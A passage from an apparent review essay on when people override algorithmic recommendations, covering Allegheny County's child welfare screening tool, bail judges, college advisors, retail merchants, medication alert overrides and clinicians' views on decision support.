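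Workers' decisions already followed the corrected score to some extent before the tool existed. In the months before August 2016, they screened in 58% of the referrals that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with about 45% of referrals overall. After the tool arrived, that rate rose to 71%, so workers did not ignore it. But the displayed score cannot easily explain the whole increase, since the tool did not show the label for most of these referrals. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most still received fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may also have made workers pay more attention to families' histories.

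Transcripts from a similar hotline in Douglas County, Colorado, make it more plausible that Allegheny's workers relied mainly on their own reading of the case. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed recorded team meetings about 207 referrals, some of which came with a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they often said that the algorithm lacked context or gave too much weight to the past. The researchers found only two instances in which a high score led workers to change a decision. If Allegheny's workers also disregarded middling scores, the large difference among scores of 11 to 15 could have arisen without their noticing any errors.

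The most direct evidence that workers in Allegheny noticed errors is a survey done for the county. Nearly three-quarters of call screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. They responded by telling a supervisor, checking the data or contacting technical staff. The office was small, with 23 call screener positions in 2019, and the survey does not show whether the suspicious scores were the ones the fault had affected.

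Workers who rely on their own judgment may protect a child without reporting the error in the software. The software will then keep producing wrong scores for other families, including those whose workers are too busy to read the file.

The comparison also has two problems. First, the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero causes no error if the right answer is zero, so families with long histories were more exposed. Among referrals with the same corrected score, the odds that workers would screen one in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. A lower score should not make workers more worried, so these families were probably at higher risk in ways that even the corrected score missed.

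Second, the corrected score may include information that nobody had during the call, because analysts calculated it later. By then, the record might name a different person as the suspected abuser, for example. If workers screened in a family and the investigation added damaging facts to its record, those facts could have raised the family's corrected score. It would then look as though workers had noticed that the original score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores less than the false zeros did, but they could not reproduce the fault to separate the two effects.

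Even without these problems, a corrected score is only a prediction. When the county introduced the tool, a child whom a court later removed from home had a higher removal score than a child who stayed at home about 70% of the time. A worker who departs from the displayed score and agrees with the corrected one has therefore moved towards a better estimate, but may still have made the wrong decision.

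### Why follow-up outcomes cannot settle the question

The investigators could not see the scores, so their investigations provide a separate check on the workers' choices. Among screened-in referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, such as help to reduce the risk at home, but only 15% of the others. The table shows these rates for 100 referrals of each kind, using 55% for "more than half".

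| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Score too low | Score right or too high |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 100 | 100 |
| Screened in | 60 | 30 |
| Accepted for services after investigation | 33 | about 5 |
| Screened out, so nobody investigated | 40 | 70 |

This suggests that workers had good reason to screen in so many of the underestimated referrals. But it does not show how many children they missed, because nobody investigated the 110 referrals in the last row. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision researchers want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can observe.

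The county's records would look the same whether 10% or 50% of the 110 referrals involved a child who needed services. At 10%, there would be 49 such referrals in total, and workers would have caught 38 of them, or 78%. At 50%, there would be 93, and the 38 that workers caught would be only 41%.

Workers based their decisions partly on the call, which the score did not reflect, so the families they screened out were probably safer than screened-in families with the same score. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the two groups are alike. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for missing outcomes, but they need some known outcomes for every kind of case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that this condition fails if experts always screen out a certain kind of referral. Investigating a random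 sample of those referrals would solve the problem but intrude on families whom every worker considered safe.

The observable outcomes are also imperfect. An investigator who reads the same file as the hotline worker may give too much weight to the same facts. The visit itself may reduce the danger, making the original decision look unnecessary. Removal from home, which the tool predicts, is a poor measure too, because the agency can protect many children without separating the family. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues found that workers treated some referrals as high-risk even though models trained to predict removal did not.

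Hospital records avoid part of the problem because they exist whether or not anyone investigated. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, used statewide hospital records for this reason. Allegheny County has also checked its scores against hospital data. Among children with a removal score of 20, 0.65% went to hospital because of self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1. This is evidence that the score measures a real risk, but it does not show whether workers were right to override it. To judge that, researchers would need hospital records for the families that workers screened out, and would still have to account for what workers had heard on the phone.

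### What an explanation might have changed

Hotline workers saw a score but not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues guess that displaying the inputs could have had either of two opposite effects. Workers might have spotted the fault, for example by seeing "earlier reports: 0" for a family with six. Or they might have trusted the displayed inputs, stopped opening the original files, and so missed more children at risk.

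The first guess depends on the explanation showing each variable's value. A list of variable names, the kind of explanation that helped participants forecast demand, would not have exposed this fault, because it would have included earlier reports whether the software had found six or none. Such a list might even have led workers to assume that the score already reflected the six reports.

The county's survey gives some support to the second guess. More than 60% of respondents said they rarely or never searched the records again when a score was high. Most of them said this was because they had already searched the records or because the score was based on the same data. The latter reason makes sense if the software reads the data correctly, but here it often did not.

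De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers did well largely because they could open the original records, had time to read them and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired later would do as well. These conditions were fragile. The county reports that in late 2017, when it was short of staff and calls had increased, workers began sorting referrals by how serious the allegation sounded, before completing the usual review. Some referrals they had set aside as not serious turned out a week or two later to have high scores.

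Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* and found that they were also unsure what information the score already covered. How much they relied on the tool depended on what they knew about the family beyond the model's data and on what they believed the tool could do. In the county's survey, however, 89% of respondents said they understood the data sources. Both findings can be true, since a worker may know that the tool uses jail records but not whether it has counted a particular arrest, which the worker needs to know when deciding whether to adjust the score.

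### Racial disparities

When workers departed from the score, they also changed which families the county investigated. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent the researchers better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives corrected figures.

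| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers adjusted for context that the score handled badly. In GroupLens' research summary *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker says that "somebody who was in prison 10 years ago" has no bearing on the present. The score counts jail records, which may reflect unequal policing, so disregarding an old prison sentence can narrow the racial gap.

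But workers reduced the disparity only in comparison with a policy that the county never adopted. The gap in workers' decisions was about the same before and after the county introduced the tool. The policy would also have screened in more children of both races, which makes the comparison less direct. When Fogliato and colleagues held the total number of investigations constant, they still found a larger gap for the tool alone (15 points) than for workers using it (9 points).

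A smaller gap does not prove that workers were correcting mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues found that, at the same score, workers were more likely to screen in referrals involving Black children, both before and after the county introduced the tool. This could reflect relevant facts from the calls, bias, or both. Comparing accuracy does not resolve the question. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers in the original analysis, but 2 points less accurate with the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that their data could not show which was better.

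### Later versions of the tool

The county replaced the first version in November 2018. The new version dropped the prediction of further reports and most behavioural health records. At the workers' request, it added information about the current allegation, so the score now reflects some of what only the workers had known. The county also gave workers a way to report scores that seemed wrong, and began developing automatic alerts for sudden changes in the data.

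Another change made underestimated scores more dangerous. If the highest score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the default is now to screen the referral out, and workers have to override the tool to investigate. A false zero, which in the first version could remove a prompt to investigate, could now prompt workers to screen the referral out.

The tool remains in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described it as estimating the chance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. In October 2026, the department still said on its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that staff use the score alongside their own experience to decide whether to investigate.

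## Override records from courts, colleges, companies and hospitals

Court records on bail have the same selective labels problem as Allegheny's hotline records, since a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which lets researchers estimate the missing outcomes.

Researchers evaluate an override by comparing its recorded outcome with what would have happened if the person had followed the recommendation, which they have to estimate.

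### Estimating what would have happened

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method for doing this with bail judges, who decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial. In the city studied, judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention.

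A judge may override the algorithm simply out of strictness, and a stricter judge may see less misconduct without predicting it better. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they estimate how much misconduct there would have been if a judge who released 80% of defendants had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

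Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 128 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 16%. An algorithm would also have released 800 people, including 700 of those the judge released. Of those 700, 91 committed misconduct. The judge and the algorithm disagree about 200 people. The judge released 100 whom the algorithm would have detained, and 37 of them committed misconduct. The judge also detained 100 whom the algorithm would have released. If fewer than 37 of these would have committed misconduct, the judge's overrides increased misconduct, but the records can't show how many would have because all 100 were in jail.

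Other judges' decisions can be used to estimate the missing number. Suppose that judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct among 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it among 13%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all of them gives 14%, or 112 of the 800. Subtracting the 91 known cases leaves 21 among the 100 detained defendants. The judge's overrides therefore replaced 21 cases of misconduct with 37.

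This works only if different judges see similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues confirmed that defendants' recorded characteristics were similar across judges after accounting for time and shift. Without random assignment, they could have concluded very little. They would have had to allow for anywhere from none to all of the detained defendants committing misconduct if released, which puts the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

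The line must also continue in the same direction beyond the data, which is fairly safe to assume here because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The method assumes that the recorded outcome is what the decision-maker is supposed to care about. It suits bail decisions unusually well because the law gives judges a single aim, whereas a sentencing judge may have several.

### How bail judges compared with the algorithm

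The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of its recommendations to release, for an overall override rate of 18%.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, while the other 10% did better. Across all judges, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of roughly 41% to 97%. Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges, since those who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second.

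Judges might have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups more equally. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate judges do not seem to have given up accuracy for fairness.

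These judges already had feature transparency. The report they received on each defendant included all the risk factors the algorithm used, and they had training in how it calculated the scores. This may have improved their decisions, as it did in the demand forecasting experiments, but most of their overrides were still not worthwhile.

### Whether the better judges used private information

The same report contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and telephone number, and an official's warning that the defendant might threaten a witness. Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judges had seen, which is rare in studies of overrides.

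The researchers divided the judges into a weaker group, each with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group of everyone else. The misconduct rate averaged 3.5 points above the algorithm's for the weaker judges and 1.5 points below it for the stronger ones. Some of this gap may be luck, because the researchers sorted the judges by their results in the same cases.

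The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues then built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. If the judges had followed those predictions, their defendants' misconduct rates would have been nearly the same in both groups, and slightly above the algorithm's. The stronger judges did better than their predicted decisions, and the weaker judges did worse. The difference between the groups therefore came from something other than how they handled the algorithm's inputs.

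Angelova and colleagues think the stronger judges' advantage came from private information, though they describe the evidence as suggestive. Adding the extra facts in the report to the model explained only another 0.3 points of the weaker judges' 3.5-point shortfall and hardly any of the stronger judges' advantage. The stronger judges may have noticed things that are hard to code, such as how the details of a charge fit together.

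They may also have chosen better conditions of release. They were 12.8 points more likely than the weaker judges to require supervision and 9.3 points more likely to set drug and alcohol conditions. If such conditions prevent misconduct, these judges could have had better results without being better at predicting who was dangerous.

The weaker judges' errors are clearer. They were less likely than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant news. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger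 judges' rate barely changed.

In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones to mental health, substance abuse and money. The algorithm uses none of these factors, so the absence of a fact from its inputs is not enough reason for a judge to act on that fact. Judges did not seem to learn the difference through experience, because years of service did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

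### What college advisors learn from students

A college advisor can respond to a warning in many more ways than a bail judge, who has roughly two options. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a program at Georgia State University in which software estimated how much support each student needed and specially trained advisors decided what to do. In a randomized trial, students in the program had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years than students with ordinary advising. The program combined software with more intensive advising, so this result does not show how much the advisors' own knowledge contributed.

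Advisors learned things in conversation that administrative data rarely include. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another was in college because their father had pressured them, so the advisor looked for classes that might inspire them. Advisors also treated similar requests differently. One student who felt uncomfortable in a math course wanted to retake it in the summer, and the advisor agreed because the student had managed summer classes before. Another wanted a break from math, and the advisor urged them to take it anyway to stay on track.

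To check whether such knowledge affected decisions more widely, the researchers adapted Alur and colleagues' test by swapping advisors' actions between students with nearly identical data. An advisor's action can change a student's grades or enrollment, so a significant result may mean that advisors knew something beyond the data, that their actions had an effect, or both.

Schechtman and colleagues tested 20 kinds of action, such as correcting a schedule or referring a student to career counseling, and found a significant result for five. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions advisors logged, or 67%. They conclude that advisors plausibly targeted about two-thirds of their actions using information the algorithm lacked.

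This estimate is generous because it counts every action of the five kinds, including routine ones. One of the five was recommending a schedule, which advisors did for most students by default. Recommending a schedule predicted enrollment the next term, but students who ask for a spring schedule probably already plan to come back. The researchers prove that records of data, actions and outcomes alone can never show whether an action worked because the advisor knew something, so they also read the advisors' notes.

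The notes show that some of the information was simple. Three of the five actions predicted worse outcomes, apparently because advisors took them when a student was already in trouble. One of these was telling a student to make an appointment. Advisors gave 166 reasons for doing so, and 109 concerned low engagement, typically that the student had missed an appointment or never booked one, which software could easily record.

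The test also used only data from when students first enrolled, such as high school grades. An advisor who reacted to last term's college grades would appear to have private information, even if the real software had those grades too. The researchers could not obtain the software's past scores, so they don't know when advisors disagreed with it. Their study is evidence that advisors know useful things about students, but it cannot show whether advisors override the software well.

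### Overrides in companies

A company can run an experiment instead of estimating missing outcomes. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a car parts retailer. Software recommended removing certain products from stores, and merchants could override it and keep them. For each product, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest.

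The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software has little sales history for a newer part, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits will soon be old enough to need repairs. For an older part, past sales already reflect most of what the merchant knows. If this is right, the retailer could let merchants override the software only for growing products, without judging the reason for each override.

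Forecasting records suggest that the size of an override is another sign of whether it is useful. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust a computer's prediction of demand. Researchers can check such forecasts because companies record sales whether or not a planner changed the prediction. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse.

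A planner who knows that a big customer has just cancelled an order has a specific reason to make a large change to the forecast, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example. A small change is more likely to be tinkering. But size is only a rough guide, because large changes can also be wrong. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

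### Medication alerts

Hospitals have the largest collection of override records, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unsafe doses and drugs that interact badly, and logs what they do next. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

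Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. Usually, pharmacists or doctors read the patient's chart and decide whether the override was reasonable under clinical guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of which used this approach. The table shows results from one of them, by Nanji and colleagues, which covered several types of alert.

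| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and few of the kidney ones. A hospital could not have inferred this difference from the override rates alone.

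Some of the reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts are good examples of scrutability, because the doctor knew a specific fact that the software had wrong or lacked. Poly and colleagues list cases in which the allergy information in the record was wrong, the medication list was out of date, or the alert depended on a patient's weight that the record did not contain. In other cases, the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction.

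Other reasons are much less informative. "Will monitor" is among the most common, and a doctor can select it without having read the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined warnings about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and in 650 of these overrides they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Measuring again is a sensible way to check an input, but it postpones the decision, and the click does not show that anyone did it.

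Chart reviewers can also misjudge an override when the doctor relied on information that isn't in the chart. If a patient says a supposed allergy was only an upset stomach, and the doctor doesn't write this down, a reviewer will see a doctor ignoring an allergy. Reviewers can also wrongly approve an override because the doctor picked an acceptable reason from a menu. Their standards seem to vary too. Nanji and colleagues' reviewers approved of 12% of overrides of interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers the same three years, but its reviewers approved of 68%, even though they sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. That study's hospitals had already screened out many unimportant alerts, which makes the higher figure more surprising.

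Many overrides correct the same fault. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of the alerts, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One combination of blood thinners caused about half of the alerts. Some false alarms occurred because the software did not use details about the patient, such as a heart measurement that shows whether a drug is likely to be dangerous. Developers could correct this kind of mistake in the software so that prescribers would not have to keep overriding the same alerts.

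*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert with a similar fault. It prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because depression was on the patient's problem list, whatever the reason for the admission. Nurses may be right nearly every time they dismiss such an alert. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, and clinicians then miss the alerts that matter.

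### Why a high override rate is not evidence of scrutability

Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are justified. The first dismisses 800 without reading them, including 80 of the justified ones. The second reads every alert and also dismisses 800, but only 10 of those are justified. Both have an override rate of 80%, although only the second can tell justified alerts from unjustified ones.

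Checking whether overrides were appropriate doesn't help much in assessing doctors' judgment. Of the first doctor's 800 overrides, 720 (90%) were appropriate, because 90% of the alerts were false alarms. For the second doctor, 99% were appropriate. A hospital that found 90% of overrides appropriate might think its doctors were exercising good judgment even if they were not reading the alerts. In the eardrum study, where the advice was nearly always right, the same kind of figure made the doctors' judgment look worse than it was.

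Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to what people know. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. They had presumably learned nothing new about defendants in those weeks, but releasing a dangerous one had become riskier for their careers.

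A recommendation can also make a decision easier to defend. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations to judges. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, and Albright thinks they may have changed the consequences of such decisions for judges. A low override rate may therefore mean that judges agree with the algorithm, or that they feel safer with its support.

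To measure scrutability, a hospital would have to find out how often its doctors override both justified and unjustified alerts, which means examining accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* uses random samples of accepted and overridden alerts. The researchers also had to correct the logs, because many physicians accepted an alert and then placed the same order again, which the researchers counted as an override if it happened within 48 hours.

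## What clinicians say they need in order to disagree

Override logs record what a doctor clicked, but seldom what the doctor had seen or why they disagreed. To find that out, researchers interview clinicians or have them think aloud as they decide. Most of these studies have between 7 and 30 participants. They are useful for learning what kinds of information clinicians weigh against a recommendation, but not for estimating how often clinicians do this. They also rarely show whether a clinician was right to disagree, because most have no correct answer to compare with.

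### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians in the United States to treat four sepsis patients on a computer while thinking aloud. For three of the patients, software recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when its recommendations differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients.

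Seven clinicians ignored the software in every decision, and sometimes didn't mention its recommendation. Two accepted at least part of its advice every time. Three followed it completely when they were unsure and dismissed it otherwise. The largest group, 12 clinicians, negotiated, accepting some parts of a recommendation and rejecting or postponing others. One of them thought a vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluid did not work. A hospital log with only "accepted" and "overridden" as options could not record that decision accurately.

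Negotiating can be sensible, as it was for this doctor, who had a plan for finding out whether the drug was necessary. But it can also be a habitual compromise, like going halfway to every forecast in the demand experiments. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that even the negotiators tended to trust or doubt the software to the same degree, whatever type of patient they were treating.

### Checking the recommendation against the patient

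Eleven of the 24 clinicians said, unprompted, that a useful next step would be a bedside check that the software could not make. One option was to raise the patient's legs, which briefly returns blood to the heart and shows whether more fluid would help. One doctor would do this and an ultrasound scan whenever the software's fluid recommendation differed from their own, and would set the dose based on the result. Another considered one or two such findings more reliable than any of the algorithm's data. During the study, the clinicians had roughly the same data as the software and could not examine a patient, so they were only describing what they would do.

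Clinicians elsewhere describe other facts that a system may lack. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven intensive care nurses and resident doctors in Bristol for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*. The interviewees spoke of "end-of-bed" information. For example, a patient's measurements may be good enough for a move to an ordinary ward, but the patient may be delirious and need constant help to stay safe. For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 British professionals, mostly general practitioners (GPs), about a hypothetical tool for patients with several long-term conditions. One GP said that you can hear straight away on the phone when a depressed patient has improved. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*,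 clinicians in Kenya who had used a real system said that it sometimes recommended drugs that were not available in the country.

Sometimes the clinician doesn't have the missing fact either, but knows to ask for it. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 professionals for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. One, a pharmacist, explained that patients often don't mention herbal treatments because they don't think of them as medicine. Software that doesn't ask about herbs cannot warn of an interaction with them, and clinicians may take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

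*Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025), a review of 21 qualitative studies, found similar gaps, including free-text notes, conversations with patients and bedside observations. The review is not fully independent of the 2023 sepsis study, which is one of the four studies it cites on bedside observations.

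Bedside impressions can also mislead clinicians. A nurse quoted in the review said that emergency doctors dismissed sepsis warnings because the patient looked stable, although the tool was meant to warn them before the patient got worse. A patient's stable appearance is only weak evidence against a prediction about the next few hours.

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, observed six intensive care teams on their rounds and then had 25 physicians in specialist training think aloud about complex sepsis cases. The clinicians acknowledged that ultrasound, leg raises and physical examination are open to interpretation. When unsure, they often gave a small treatment and watched what happened. One said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". The patient's response gives the doctor information that neither the doctor nor the software had when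 the recommendation appeared.

One of the cases nearly tests whether doctors can catch an outdated input. The screen flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease, a reason to limit fluid, but a written summary mentioned a recent heart scan that showed no current valve disease. The model used diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, but not the scan. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for more evidence and decided the patient could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the system would have suggested. None of the six who had the case without AI gave more than a litre. Displaying the old diagnosis seems to have prompted physicians to check it, though only five saw it and nobody knows whether more fluid was the better choice.

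### What clinicians ask to see

In 13 of the 21 studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians wanted to know which variables had most influenced a prediction. They were mainly interested in variables they could change and had less use for factors such as age. One anaesthetist, for instance, wanted to know what blood pressure would reduce the patient's risk. This preference makes sense for choosing a treatment, but a doctor checking for missing information needs to see every input, including those nobody can change.

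For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about software that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Ten asked for useful data such as trends rather than single routine measurements, nine for information such as the patient's history and other illnesses, and six for the system's level of certainty and possible bias. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional. The table shows how far meeting such requests would help clinicians catch mistakes caused by information the system doesn't have.

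| Request | Mistake it could expose | Mistake it could leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trends over time | A false reading that does not fit the others | A symptom that nobody recorded |
| History and other illnesses | An outdated or wrong diagnosis | Something the patient never mentioned |
| The most influential variables | A prediction that depends on a false value | A missing input, if the list shows only the top few |
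| Level of certainty | A prediction based on too little data | A confident prediction that lacks a decisive fact |

Neither the design recommendations that Rahman and colleagues report nor the minimum requirements in Cooper and colleagues' interviews include a list of the information the system lacks. Clinicians may think they already know what is missing. Interviewers also tend to ask how a system should explain its output, which invites answers about the information it used. But the child welfare hotline workers who were unsure what their score covered show that users cannot always work out what is missing.

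A doctor in the 2023 sepsis study had assumed that a recommendation depended on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart. When the explanation did not show it, the doctor thought the software had probably not considered it. But the chart showed only the five most influential variables, and the pressure could have been the sixth. The clinicians in Bristol suggested a summary with more detail a click away. That would let people check whether the software had considered a variable, provided that the detail included a complete list of inputs and they opened it.

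The content of a short explanation also matters. In the 2026 think-aloud study, Sivaraman and colleagues saw no sign that features a patient shared with similar patients influenced physicians, but unusual features made them look again. This supports the earlier criticism of the prescribing experiment's explanation, which listed only typical features.

Requests about uncertainty are harder to satisfy. The think-aloud software made no recommendation about a treatment if fewer than 10 of 100 similar patients had received it. This was an honest way to handle sparse data, but one physician complained that the display "never really provided an answer". Physicians preferred what one called "true data", meaning concrete statistics about identifiable groups of patients. In several studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians doubted that a precise percentage was useful for an individual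 patient, and one hospital replaced percentages with three risk levels.

A prototype described in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024) shows how uncertain a sepsis prediction is and suggests which laboratory tests would reduce the uncertainty, so the doctor knows which missing values to fill in. But it works only for gaps the designers anticipated, which do not include observations such as a patient's grey skin.

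### What stops clinicians from disagreeing

Disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing. In a survey reported in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists most often said they would order more tests if AI contradicted them, while others would ask a colleague or review the wider record. British GPs told Cooper and colleagues that they have only ten minutes per patient. Sixteen of the 20 professionals in that study wanted an experienced clinician and an informed patient to oversee any decision, but one GP would not double-check the tool because checking would remove much of its value.

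Clinicians say they are more sceptical of AI recommendations when patients are sicker. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, compared with 44% for critically ill ones. Clinicians also have the least time to check recommendations for critically ill patients, so they may be least able to question the recommendations they doubt.

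Rank also affects how easily clinicians can disagree. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that AI tools become bargaining chips within a team, because data in black and white "will always be trusted more than someone's gut feeling". One nurse quoted in Parsons and colleagues' review thought a risk score could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital when doctors wanted to discharge them. But if the score is falsely low, the nurse has to argue against both the doctor and the score, perhaps with only an impression as evidence. Nurses often spend the most time with a patient, so they may be the most likely to notice a missing fact, even though they may have little authority to act on it.

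Confident wording can make it harder for clinicians to disagree with AI. Seventeen of the 22 professionals whom Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain. A surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes can usually be detected, partly because the doctor sounds unsure. AI may give no such sign, and "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it". An emergency doctor in the second year of practice was more positive and described AI as a silent supervisor. Some also feared being blamed if they overrode a recommendation and the patient did badly, which is as much a legal problem as a psychological one.

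Evidence is mixed on whether senior clinicians are more willing to disagree with software. In the 2023 sepsis study, experience did not seem to predict who ignored the software, and both clinicians who always accepted some of its advice were senior physicians. In the eardrum experiment, Yi and colleagues found that professors accepted 66% of suggestions that conflicted with their first diagnosis, while senior trainees accepted 84% and junior trainees 80%.

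### Stated needs and actual behaviour

Clinicians' opinions of a tool can be a poor guide to how it affects them. In the 2023 study, participants rated recommendations with a feature attribution 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale than plain-text ones. Yet they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, and 33% of the time when they saw no recommendation. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of explanations on decisions, since each version covered only 24 decisions and the margin of error around 42% runs from roughly 24% to 61%. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the software may have raised the ratings. But the larger prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues had a similar result. Doctors who rated an explanation as useful were no more likely to follow the advice.

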